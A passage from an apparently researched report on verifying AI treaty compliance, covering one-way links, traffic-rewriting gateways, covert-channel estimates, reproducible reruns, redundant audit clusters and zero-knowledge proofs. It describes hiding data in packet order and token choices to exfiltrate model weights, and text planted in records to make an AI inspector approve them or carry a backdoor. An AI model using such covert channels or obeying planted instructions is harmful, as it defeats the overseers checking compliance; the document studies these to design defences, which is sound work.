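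Raw measurements are therefore dangerous to send. The seismic sensors for the test ban were to transmit about 100 million bits a day, and a second instrument beside them would not have recorded exactly the same noise. If a doctored sensor could alter one bit in a thousand without anyone noticing, it could hide 100,000 bits a day. A governance module that measures power should reduce its readings to a verdict before sending anything out of the building. The host's own meter will then usually give the same verdict. When the readings are close to the threshold, the two meters may give different verdicts even if neither has been tampered with, so a doctored module could send either verdict without being detected.

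Digital records suit this method better because the host can keep perfect copies. Unless reruns of an AI model match exactly, they leave some room for hidden bits. Exact reproduction would therefore help the host catch a leaking module and the inspector catch false records.

Exact prediction protects only the contents of the message. A doctored module could send the right report, character for character, and still leak the host's secrets by another route. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* is similarly limited, since it assumes that a trustworthy system for collecting the data already exists and that any cheating involves the data themselves.

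## One-way links, duplicated signals and re-timed traffic

A report with the right text can still carry a hidden message in variations in the light on the cable or in the timing of its transmission. The host can control both by putting its own equipment between the module and the inspector, but that equipment could then alter the reports the inspector receives. The designs below address this risk by giving each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends.

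### Which way a data diode faces

A data diode is a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. In the simplest optical version, the sending end of a fiber has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry for *unidirectional gateway*, describes such hardware as physically unable to send anything back. Ordinary network software expects a reply to each message, but a sender using a diode has to work without one, for example by sending everything several times.

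Designers can add an optical isolator, which rotates the polarization of light by 45 degrees between two polarizing filters. Light going forward lines up with the second filter and passes, while light going backward rotates a further 45 degrees, meets the first filter at a right angle and is blocked. An isolator works only for a certain range of wavelengths, so Cankaya recommends also leaving out the laser at the receiving end. The host can also monitor the fiber on both sides of the isolator for light traveling the wrong way.

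A diode's direction determines what it protects. In Cankaya's system, an inward diode lets the inspector send challenges into the evaluation environment, the sealed set of computers that checks secret records. Nothing can return through that link, so the result has to leave by another route, which the host controls separately.

An inward diode does not stop the inspector from sending hidden commands. Choosing one record out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a list of 3,200 challenges could hide about 64,000 bits of instructions for a doctored device inside. The host could read the list and still be unable to tell random choices from coded ones. If both parties chose the records together, by the method described below, the inspector would no longer control which ones were chosen.

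An outward diode, which passes data only from the module to the inspector, stops the inspector from sending the module commands or altered software. This protects the host against remote sabotage, but it doesn't limit what leaves the module. The diode would let through a terabyte of model weights as well as a compliance result.

### The outgoing path, step by step

Suppose that the module sends the inspector hashes of the data center's traffic. Cankaya's outgoing path has four steps.

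1. The inspector's device computes a hash and sends it along a fiber.
2. A passive splitter copies the light. The host computes the same hash from its own records and compares the two.
3. The host's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal, then back into light from the host's own laser, and sends it on at a scheduled time.
4. Another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing light to the inspector's device, which checks that the host changed nothing.

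A passive splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other. It contains no transistors, firmware or updatable logic, as Cankaya emphasizes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. Either party can examine one under a microscope. If a thorough examination would destroy the splitter, the parties can keep spares on site so that they can take any splitter to a laboratory at short notice.

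Each copy takes some light from the original signal, so the receivers must be sensitive enough to read what is left. The Fiber Optic Association's guide *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* notes that a splitter can also combine signals. Someone at the monitoring end could therefore shine light back into the link, so the fibers carrying the copies need isolators too.

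Converting the signal to electricity and back removes messages hidden in the light itself. Suppose the inspector's device makes some pulses 3 percent brighter than others. The host's receiver registers each pulse as a 1, and the host's laser then produces a new pulse. The extra brightness is lost, as is any pattern in the polarization or wavelength.

Sending hashes on a schedule prevents the device from hiding messages in their timing, but it could still hide them in their order. A device free to arrange ten hashes in any order could convey log₂(10!) ≈ 22 bits. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, therefore proposes sending hashes in batches at fixed intervals, in the order of the original traffic. The device attaches no timestamps, because their last digits could also carry a message, so each party records the arrival times itself.

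| Step | What the inspector must trust | What the host must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the hash | Its own device, and that the device receives all the traffic | That the device has no other way to send data out |
| Copy the hash to the host | That the splitter only copies light | The same, and its own computer and records |
| Send the hash on | Nothing, if the next step works | Its own equipment |
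| Return a copy to the inspector's device | The splitter, and that nobody alters the signal after it | That the returning fiber leads only to the device |

If the host only watches its copy, it may discover a leak too late. A single doctored hash is long enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key, and the inspector would have the key before the host finished comparing. But the host's equipment already holds each hash until its scheduled time, so it could also wait for the comparison and block any hash that doesn't match. Cankaya requires this kind of agreement before results leave the evaluation environment.

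The inspector has a harder problem, because if its device finds that the host changed a hash, it has to raise an alarm from inside the host's building, over a link that runs through the equipment that made the change. The device could stop sending, but the host could carry on with forged hashes. Signatures would prevent this, as long as the scheme allows only one valid signature per message. Cankaya suggests having the device sign running summaries of all earlier hashes, so that the inspector would also notice any that went missing. He leaves open what a secure alarm channel would look like, and whether the inspector should keep a representative or its own equipment in or near the building.

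### Placing the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway, the Secure Gateway Device, that combines this outgoing path with controls on customer traffic. It normally sits between the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic and the network that distributes requests to the servers. Every link between the AI chips and the outside world has to pass through such a device. A large site would use many gateways, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips.

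The arrangement fails if traffic can bypass it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that taps must intercept all or almost all communication with the chips, including any by radio or power line.

Both parties could misuse the customer link. The host could hide the results of forbidden work in ordinary answers and have an accomplice collect them. If the inspector had doctored the gateway, it could add the host's secrets to traffic addressed to its own agents, who pose as customers. The gateway could also alter the answers. Cankaya therefore gives the host passive copies of the traffic from both sides of the gateway, so the host can compare what went in with what came out.

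### What the active warden rewrites

Inside the gateway, an active warden receives each packet, rewrites the fields where a sender could hide a message, and forwards it. Some fields are easy to clean. For example, the padding that fills out short packets has no meaning, so the warden sets it to zeros.

Other fields have to vary. When a customer's computer opens a connection, it picks a port number, which identifies the program that should receive the reply. The customer can send one hidden bit by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to about 10 megabytes a day. When the data center opens a connection, it typically chooses among 28,232 ports, so each connection can carry almost 15 hidden bits.

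The warden replaces the port a customer chose with a random one and stores both in a table. Suppose a customer sends a request from port 5001 and the warden substitutes 41733. The server sends its answer to 41733, and the warden changes the port back to 5001 before the answer leaves. The customer receives the answer as usual, and the port they chose never reaches the server.

Many connections also number the data they carry, starting from a random value. If the warden raises that starting value by 6,000, it has to add 6,000 to every later number in that direction and subtract 6,000 from the acknowledgments that come back. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the warden needs about 200 bytes of memory to track each connection.

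The parties can't simply agree on a formula for these values, because an outsider who could predict a connection's starting number might insert false data into the connection or take it over. The values therefore have to be unpredictable, but whoever generates them can use them to send messages.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

The gateway solves this with a coin-flip protocol, in which both parties contribute to each random number. Suppose the warden needs an eight-bit number. The host's device and the inspector's device each pick a number. Each device then hashes its number together with a long secret random string, which prevents guessing, and sends the hash to the other.

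Once each side has the other's hash, they reveal their numbers and strings and check them against the hashes. They then combine the numbers using XOR, which gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match.

| | Bits | Decimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Host's number | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 178 |
| Inspector's number | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 108 |
| Result | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 222 |

For any number the inspector picks, each of the 256 possible results comes from exactly one choice by the host. If the host picks at random, every result is therefore equally likely. The same is true if the inspector picks at random, so one honest party is enough to make the result random. The hashes make both parties choose before either sees the other's number. Without them, an inspector who wanted the result to be 0 could wait for the host to reveal its number, say 178, and then answer 178.

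As in Desmedt's protocol, whoever learns the result first could stop the exchange to avoid an unwanted number. The gateway limits this by producing numbers in bulk and using them strictly in order, so a party that disliked one number would have to reject the whole batch. Preparing the numbers in advance also lets the warden handle each packet without waiting for a coin flip.

Both parties watch the warden's output through splitters to confirm that it uses the agreed numbers. But the inspector's device holds those numbers before the warden uses them. If the device could send them out of the building, the inspector might be able to hijack the host's connections. The coin flip is therefore safe for the host only if the outgoing path stops the device from leaking them.

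### Hashing and release

The gateway's hash processor, which only the inspector has to trust, hashes the contents of the packets. It leaves out the rewritten fields, so the host doesn't have to store them. The hashes then travel along the outgoing path described above, through a re-timing stage that the host controls.

The parties have to decide how many packets go into each hash. Chatbot services often send an answer one token at a time, each in a standard wrapper. If each hash covered one such packet and the wrapper contained nothing unpredictable, the inspector could hash a packet for each of the 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and reconstruct the answers by comparing hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting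 at least ten tokens in each packet or 100 packets in each hash.

Ten tokens may be too few, because the calculation assumes about 1,000 plausible tokens at each position and ordinary text is often more predictable. With only 50, the same chip could try every sequence of ten in about eight minutes. Grouping 100 packets leaves a much wider margin.

Larger groups also reduce the number of hashes to store, but each check takes more computation because the host has to reproduce everything that went into the challenged hash. Checking a single hash that covered a month of traffic would require rerunning a month of work. In the least efficient case, with one token per packet, the host's archive for a site with 100,000 chips would grow by 1.26 million terabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost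 of the data center. More efficient packaging and compression could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

### What a cheating host could still smuggle out

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information a cheating host could still smuggle past the inspector through the customer link. They do not estimate how much the inspector could steal from the host through the hash link, which carries only values that the host can compute for itself.

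| Where the host hides the message | Estimated maximum | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window, or about 1,900 bits a second | A fixed number of packets per connection in each window |
| Order of packets from different connections | No figure, but possibly very high | A fixed order |
| Faked failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Screening for unusual failure rates, or adding false failures |
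| Choice of tokens in the model's answers | About 40 million bits a second | Reproducible results, or added noise |

The figure for packet counts applies to one 100-gigabit-a-second link. The warden holds packets for 10 milliseconds, then releases them at full speed. In that time the link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. The host can convey log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits by choosing how many to send. Without re-timing, the gaps between packets could carry far more. Cankaya cites an earlier estimate of up to 81,913 bits a second on a link one hundredth as fast.

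The order of the packets is a bigger problem than their number, because the host controls every outgoing connection and can interleave them as it likes. If 100 connections each sent one packet in a window, the host could arrange the packets in 100! ways, enough to encode 525 bits. With 1,000 connections, it could encode about 8,500 bits per window, or 850,000 a second. Under the proposed fix, the warden would give each connection a fixed place in the order and a fixed number of packets. The host could then send messages only by opening and closing connections. Keeping the number constant presumably means sending filler when a connection has nothing to send and delaying packets when it has too many.

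The estimate for faked failures uses the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training, in which 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. The host can convey about 13 bits each time it cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens at a point it chooses, or roughly 1,250 bits a day if it does so once per failure.

That calculation leaves out the information carried by the choice of which answers to cut off. At the full output that Cankaya and colleagues assume, the site would produce about 4.3 billion answers of that length a day. An accomplice who could watch all of them would gain about 27 more bits from each failure, roughly tripling the total. Even then, the channel would carry less than 500 bytes a day, far too little for a model but enough for a short conclusion. The warden could make the signal harder to read by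 adding false failures, but this would cut off some genuine customers.

### Making the model's answers reproducible

The model's answers have by far the largest estimated capacity. The estimate of 0.1 bits per token comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025). They wanted to stop an intruder who controlled a company's servers from hiding the company's model weights in answers to customers. Their method reruns the model with the same random seed and measures how plausible each token is. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the 17-bit maximum per token, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent.

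How worrying a given percentage is depends on the amount of traffic. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service with about one terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The site in the gateway estimate produces over 70 times as much traffic, so the theft would take only days there. That is a worst case, in which all 200,000 chips run at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer.

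The remaining 0.1 bits exist because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it starts with 1.00 and adds 0.004 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008, the total rounds to 1.01. In a language model, such a difference can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. An inspector who tolerates these differences also lets the host choose between such tokens deliberately and attribute the choice to rounding.

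If the inspector can reproduce the additions in the same order, the host can no longer use that excuse. The host would have to log the random seeds and how it divided the work among chips, in addition to the software versions and request groupings that exact reruns already require. The inspector could then repeat the work on identical hardware, or use software that imitates the host's chips. Cankaya and colleagues also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that in 2026 released software whose results do not depend on which requests the chips process together. DeepSeek reports little loss of performance, which suggests that reproducible results are practical for a commercial service.

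Another option is to add slightly more noise than rounding causes, so that the host can no longer control which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen. The chips would send the warden about 50 candidate tokens with their scores, and the warden would add the noise and return its choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would add a few microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds that each token takes. But adding the noise would give the warden some control over the model's answers, so the noise would have to come from a source that neither party controls, such as the coin flip.

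Fixing the answers would still leave the smaller channels, and Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block every bit is probably futile. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages going in. Customers can write whatever they like, so an accomplice could hide instructions for secret work in ordinary requests. The inspector therefore needs other evidence of what the chips are doing.

### What nobody has tested

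Nobody has tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 million bits a second. A single 100-gigabit link is more than 2,500 times faster. Cankaya and colleagues call for tests on real hardware and for security specialists to attack the design.

Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden that can handle 100 gigabits a second. But that warden was designed for a setting where one party controls it and everyone relies on that party. Cankaya writes that nobody has yet built a warden as a fixed circuit, which he thinks a treaty would probably require.

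Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates that the materials for taps on the outside links of a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center, even with 100 times the expected traffic. The estimate excludes physical security and the work of designing and testing the system.

The engineering seems to be moving slowly. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a simpler tap, reports that Amodo reviewed 17 areas of work needed for checking AI use with taps and reruns, and rated 13 as not started or not on track. Cankaya's open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

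## Computing the compliance answer without showing the data

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway gives the inspector only a growing list of hashes, from which it cannot read the underlying records. To check whether those records comply with the agreement, someone has to open a sample of them, repeat the work they describe and apply the agreed rule. In Cankaya's system, this happens in the sealed evaluation environment, which might fill only three server racks.

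### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the host may run only models on an approved list. Yesterday a customer asked the host's chatbot a question. The gateway hashed the traffic in both directions, and both parties stored the hashes. An audit of that exchange would go as follows.

1. The inspector picks hashes at random, including the one for this exchange, and sends the list into the environment over a one-way link.
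2. The host supplies the matching records. It adds a manifest, which states what each stretch of traffic was, which model produced it and which settings a rerun needs.
3. Computers in the environment hash the records and compare the results with the inspector's list, so the host can't substitute cleaner records.
4. The computers rerun the declared model on the customer's question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
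5. They apply the rule, in this case by checking that the model's own hash is on the approved list.
6. They compare their verdicts. If the verdicts match, an agreed message leaves through the host's re-timing equipment, and both parties receive a copy.

If everything passes, the message could contain only the challenged hashes, which the inspector already has. If the host can't produce a record that matches its hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the model, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

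The manifest is necessary because the gateway can't detect where one file ends and the next begins. The inspector doesn't have to trust the manifest's labels, since the environment checks them against the records. The host can also give the inspector a coarse version of the manifest. The inspector could then challenge chatbot answers rather than file downloads, but it would also learn how much of each the site handles.

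The parties still have to decide where to put the environment. If each data center has its own, secret records never leave the building, even in encrypted form, but there are more sites to guard. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a mutually verified data center for such computations. This would leave fewer sites to guard but require a safe way to move the records there. Guarding matters more here than almost anywhere else in the system, because machines that the inspector programmed work directly on model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter.

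### How many records to check

As with the gateway's challenges, if a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks will expose the host with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The inspector can also use the formula in reverse. If all n records pass, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the share of false records is below about 3/n. The table gives Cankaya's figures.

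| Records checked | False share ruled out if all pass (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | above 0.030% | 99.995% |

Even a small percentage of a site's requests can be a lot of work. Cankaya's example site has 200,000 chips and handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent is 17 million requests. A host that falsified a million requests on a single day would have only a 16 percent chance of being caught by 3,000 checks. If it did this every day, the chance would reach 95 percent after 17 days. Random checks therefore work best against a covert adversary with a long project and are a weak defense against a short violation that the host needs to get away with only once.

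The formula also treats all records alike, although one record might describe a short chat and another a week of training. The inspector could correct for this by making each record's chance of selection proportional to the computing it represents. The formula further assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check succeeds only half the time, the inspector needs about twice as many checks.

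### Who repeats the work

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three ways to do the recomputation without handing over the data. They differ in who could steal from the host and who could lie about the result.

| Arrangement | Who could steal | Who could lie |
|---|---|---|
| The host's computer, in an enclosure the inspector controls | The inspector, with sensors hidden in the enclosure | The host, if its computer returns stored answers instead of recomputing them |
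| The inspector's computer, in an enclosure the host controls | The inspector, if its computer can get a signal out | The inspector, by inventing a mismatch; the host, by tampering with the computer or its result |
| A zero-knowledge proof that the host produces | The inspector, but only what the proof and the published program reveal | The host, by proving things about work that never took place |

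In the first arrangement, the enclosure stops the host from passing answers to its computer during the test. The host could still load the answers beforehand, so the inspector should have the enclosure closed before naming the records. After that, only the inputs need to go in, and their hashes already fix what they contain. The host has to search the inspector's walls for antennas and power sensors.

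In the second arrangement, a machine built by the host's rival processes the host's secrets inside the host's facility. The host controls the only route by which data can leave, which makes the secrets harder to steal but the verdict easier to tamper with. The inspector therefore needs a signature on the result and a copy of what the host's equipment sends. The host needs to repeat the calculation itself to be able to dispute a false accusation.

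### Devices that must agree

Cankaya's system uses at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each is built from different parts and has no outside connections except the agreed links. Optical splitters give every cluster the same inputs. Each cluster does the whole audit, and nothing leaves until all the results match.

Suppose the inspector has doctored its cluster to send an encryption key in place of the verdict. The key doesn't match the other two results, so it stays inside. If the host has built its own cluster to report "compliant" every time, the other two will disagree with it when they find a violation. One honest cluster is therefore enough to block a message that is false or leaks secrets. Any one cluster can also block every message, so a host could delay a bad result and blame the delay on a fault. The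 third cluster can't outvote the others, but investigators could use its answer to decide where to look first.

The protection fails if all the clusters have the same flaw. A host, or an inspector's agent posing as a customer, could write a record that exploits a bug in software the clusters share. Cankaya therefore wants the clusters to share as few components and as little code as possible. Their outputs must still be identical, which is another reason to keep them very short.

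Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers that compare results, though mainly to catch accidental faults. A closer precedent is TrustGuard, a research design from Princeton in which a small "sentry" holds back a processor's output until it has repeated the processor's arithmetic. The prototype sentry's design is 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that mathematically proving it correct is realistic. However, TrustGuard has only one sentry, which everyone has to trust.

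### A replay machine that does not know the answer

Even a cluster that one side trusts needs fast AI chips to rerun large models, and those chips are too complex to vet. Cankaya splits each cluster into a simple controller, which its owner can build and check, and a fast processor that nobody has to trust. The processor could be an ordinary commercial chip.

The controller gives the processor the declared model, the customer's question and the settings, but not the recorded answer. The processor generates an answer and sends it back, and the controller compares it with the recorded one. Even if someone doctored the processor to hide the host's violations, it wouldn't have the recorded answer to copy, so the practical way to pass is to carry out the calculation.

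The processor must not be able to find the answer in its inputs, either. The question cannot contain the answer, because the gateway hashed the question before the answer existed. But the host writes the manifest afterward and could hide the expected answer in an unusual setting, so the controller should accept only settings in a fixed format with few possible values.

In Cankaya's own example, the withheld value is an intermediate result. The host logs a hash of the numbers inside the model at its last layer and last token, and the processor has to reproduce those numbers. Almost any change earlier in the calculation would alter them, so one hash is enough to check all of it. This version is faster because the processor can read the recorded answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. But it shows only that the declared model processed the text. The host could have had a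 forbidden model write the answer and then run it through the declared one to get the hash.

### Whether anyone can repeat the whole computation

One objection is that large computer systems rarely do exactly the same thing twice. If honest reruns often differ from the originals, a cheating host can blame every mismatch on noise.

The objection now looks weak for the arithmetic of running trained models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* tested two popular software packages on rented Nvidia chips without changing their code. Results matched to the last bit, even on different cards, when the chip model, software, number format and division of work stayed the same. The only true randomness came from atomic addition, in which parallel parts of a program add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. This randomness appeared only in certain routines for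 compressed models. One version of Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with one routine and identical results with another.

In these tests, the number of requests that the chips processed together could change the rounding, but the contents of the other requests never did. A host can therefore often log just that number at each step, and the environment can replay one customer's request without opening anyone else's.

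The study's program imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip models and runs on ordinary processors. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, it predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. Checking 3,200 requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors without imitating the rounding, or at least 30 with it.

The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most leading systems, though repeated runs of several such models did match on real chips. Training is harder to repeat exactly because common training routines use atomic addition. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that making training exactly repeatable slows it by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter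 model on eight chips. When a training run splits single layers across several chips, the existing settings for repeatability reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest writing new software for that case.

The objection is stronger for everything around the model. An operating system divides the same answer into network packets differently from one run to the next, so even a perfect rerun of the model would produce different packets and different hashes. Cankaya replies that the rerun has to match only the text. The host stores the original traffic, and the environment checks it against the hashes and extracts the text to compare with the rerun. He also mentions unpublished work on network software that produces identical packets each time.

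That covers the model's answers but not the remote logins, file transfers and status messages on the same cable. Cankaya asks how far the parties could require every outgoing byte to be explainable. Where an exact match is impossible, the statistical test of Rinberg and colleagues can still limit how much the host could hide. Even an exact match doesn't prove that the program was what the host said it was. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns still needs research.

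### Who may read the test

The host wants to read any program that will handle its secrets, but the inspector may want to hide part of the program, because a host that knows the test can train its model to pass. Suppose the agreement bans models that give useful help with biological weapons. If the host sees the test questions in advance, it can train the model to refuse only those questions.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tried a way to keep both the test and the model secret, using a secure enclave. This is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of its software so that outsiders can check what is running. Each party uploads its code and may hide the sensitive portions. A tool then confirms that the hidden portions call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The program runs after both parties approve.

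In the pilot, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from a private safety benchmark that no model had processed. The evaluators did not receive the weights, and the design kept the prompts from Google. But the team couldn't rewrite all the model's software using functions from open libraries, so the evaluators accepted some code they couldn't read or check against the list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild parts of the system software to confirm its hash, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what was running.

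Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and part of the checking process. That may be acceptable when a company and a safety institute cooperate. Rival states would also have to trust the enclave's manufacturer, and Cankaya doubts that they would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or the vendors' own. Flaws in the secure chips are also a concern.

A list of safe functions stops a hidden test from opening a connection, but the inspector still decides what the test's result depends on. The inspector could write a test that returns "compliant" unless the model's first weight is negative, and the host would see only an ordinary verdict. The caps on the number of answers apply here too, but because the code is hidden, the host can't be sure that the answers concern the agreed rule.

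Secret tests are also hard to combine with matched results. The host's cluster has to run the test to confirm the verdict, and the host may have built that cluster to record the test.

The parties could make the test program open and keep only the questions secret, an approach Harack and colleagues include in their best practices as "transparent infrastructure; secret test content." The inspector could also give the host a hash of the questions before the audit and reveal the questions when it stops using them, perhaps a year later. The host could then check that they match the hash and were legitimate. Expecting this check would give the inspector a reason not to misuse the questions, but if it did misuse them, it would already have whatever the answers revealed by the time the host found out.

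### An AI inspector that reads everything

Some rules require judgment. A program can check whether a model is on a list, but deciding whether a long conversation helped someone commit fraud requires understanding what was said. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to make these judgments inside the environment, where they could read every challenged record in full.

Such an inspector must output very little information. Cankaya points to Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so giving one answer for the whole batch limits the total to two bits.

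Both sides could try to manipulate the AI inspector. The host could add text to a record telling the inspector to approve that record. An agent of the inspecting state, posing as a customer, could plant a request telling the inspector to answer "unsure" if any other record mentions a certain project. To prevent this, the environment can start a fresh copy of the inspector for every record and combine the answers with a simple program.

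Comparing the clusters' results gives less protection than usual against a doctored AI inspector. The clusters have to run the same model to give identical answers, so a backdoor in the model would produce the same wrong answer on all of them. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem.

After an audit, the machines may still hold the host's secrets, so the parties need proof that the secrets have been erased. One method is to fill the memory with random data that can't be compressed, then demand randomly chosen pieces of that data under a tight deadline. A machine that has kept some of the old data has no room for all of the new data, so it will fail some of the demands. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and several hours for its solid-state drives. Amodo has run only early experiments.

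If a machine with 1,000 gigabytes of memory secretly keeps one gigabyte, it is missing 0.1 percent of the random data, and the audit formula gives a 95 percent chance of catching it with 3,000 demands. A machine that keeps only a 256-bit key would almost certainly pass. Reading back the entire memory would catch even that, unless the key was stored in the spare capacity that solid-state drives hide from the rest of the computer.

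### What a zero-knowledge proof hides

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector's machines never handle the host's data. The host proves to the inspector a statement of the form "I know a secret w such that C(x, w) = y", where C is a program that both sides know, x is public input and y is the public result. In an audit, x could contain the gateway's hash and the hash of an approved model, while w contains the weights, the question and the answer. The program checks that w matches both hashes and that the model, given the question, produces the answer. The inspector learns only that the check succeeded.

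Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a shortcut for checking such a product. Suppose that the host claims

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. The inspector picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 23 and 31, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 85 and 193. Multiplying the claimed result by 1 and 3 also gives 85 and 193, so the claim passes. Had the host written 51 in place of 50, the last figure would have been 196. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes about a trillion multiplications and the check about 300 million.

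A real proof applies related checks to numbers that the host has committed to but not shown, and uses lookup tables for the steps that aren't multiplication. Each check reveals a random mixture of the hidden numbers, so the proof must also disguise those mixtures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast system that omits this disguise. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

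*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs by spot-checking a model's internal values, which reveals some weights and intermediate results. That may suit a customer who wants to know which model answered, but not a host whose rival is collecting the revealed values.

Proofs that hide the weights usually still reveal the model's architecture, because the program C has to describe it. Cankaya cites one system that hides the architecture of image-recognition networks and reveals only their approximate size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the architecture of large language models private too. The host also has to know C to produce the proof, so the inspector can't use a secret test program.

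### What the proofs cost

Cankaya's estimate starts from zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips about 11,000. If all 11,000 proofs pass, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that less than about 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rule. At the example site, 100 chips are 0.05 percent of the total, and they would check one request in 1.6 million. There, 0.028 percent of a day's requests is nearly 5 million, so almost that many could break the rule without being detected.

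For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips. Cankaya extrapolates this from how zkLLM's proving time grew among much smaller models.

Newer systems are far faster. Solberg reports a time of 92.5 seconds and a cost of about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026. FlashProve hides the weights and has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion per token. The last column of the table applies Cankaya's method to these speeds.

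| System | Model size | Time per proof on one chip | Hides the weights | Share ruled out by 100 chips in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes | above 0.028% |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | above 0.0032% |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes | above 0.00032% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the chips and text lengths differ. FlashProve's default proof also confirms only the one token that follows the text, which might not be enough to expose a false answer. Even so, the newer figures considerably weaken the argument that proofs require too much computation for auditing finished models.

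A more awkward problem is that these systems prove a whole-number version of the model, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals. Solberg found that the most likely next token was the same in both versions of one model at only 86.3 percent of positions. An honest host that served the ordinary version would constantly fail the check. To pass, it would have to serve customers the whole-number version, which was 8.3 percent worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A proof could instead reproduce the chip's exact rounding, but Cankaya calls that an open problem.

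Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds to prove its part of the work for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters, or nearly half an hour for the whole model. By comparison, a large training run processes millions of tokens in each step and takes many thousands of steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen parts of the training run. The host would commit to its intermediate results during training, rerun a step when challenged, and prove that samples from the rerun match the committed results. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working demonstration could be ready in about three years. Baker and colleagues had put the overhead of proving training at around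 500,000 times the cost of the training itself. Nobody has built the design behind the new estimate, and the proposal lists 13 unsolved problems.

### Why a proof needs outside evidence

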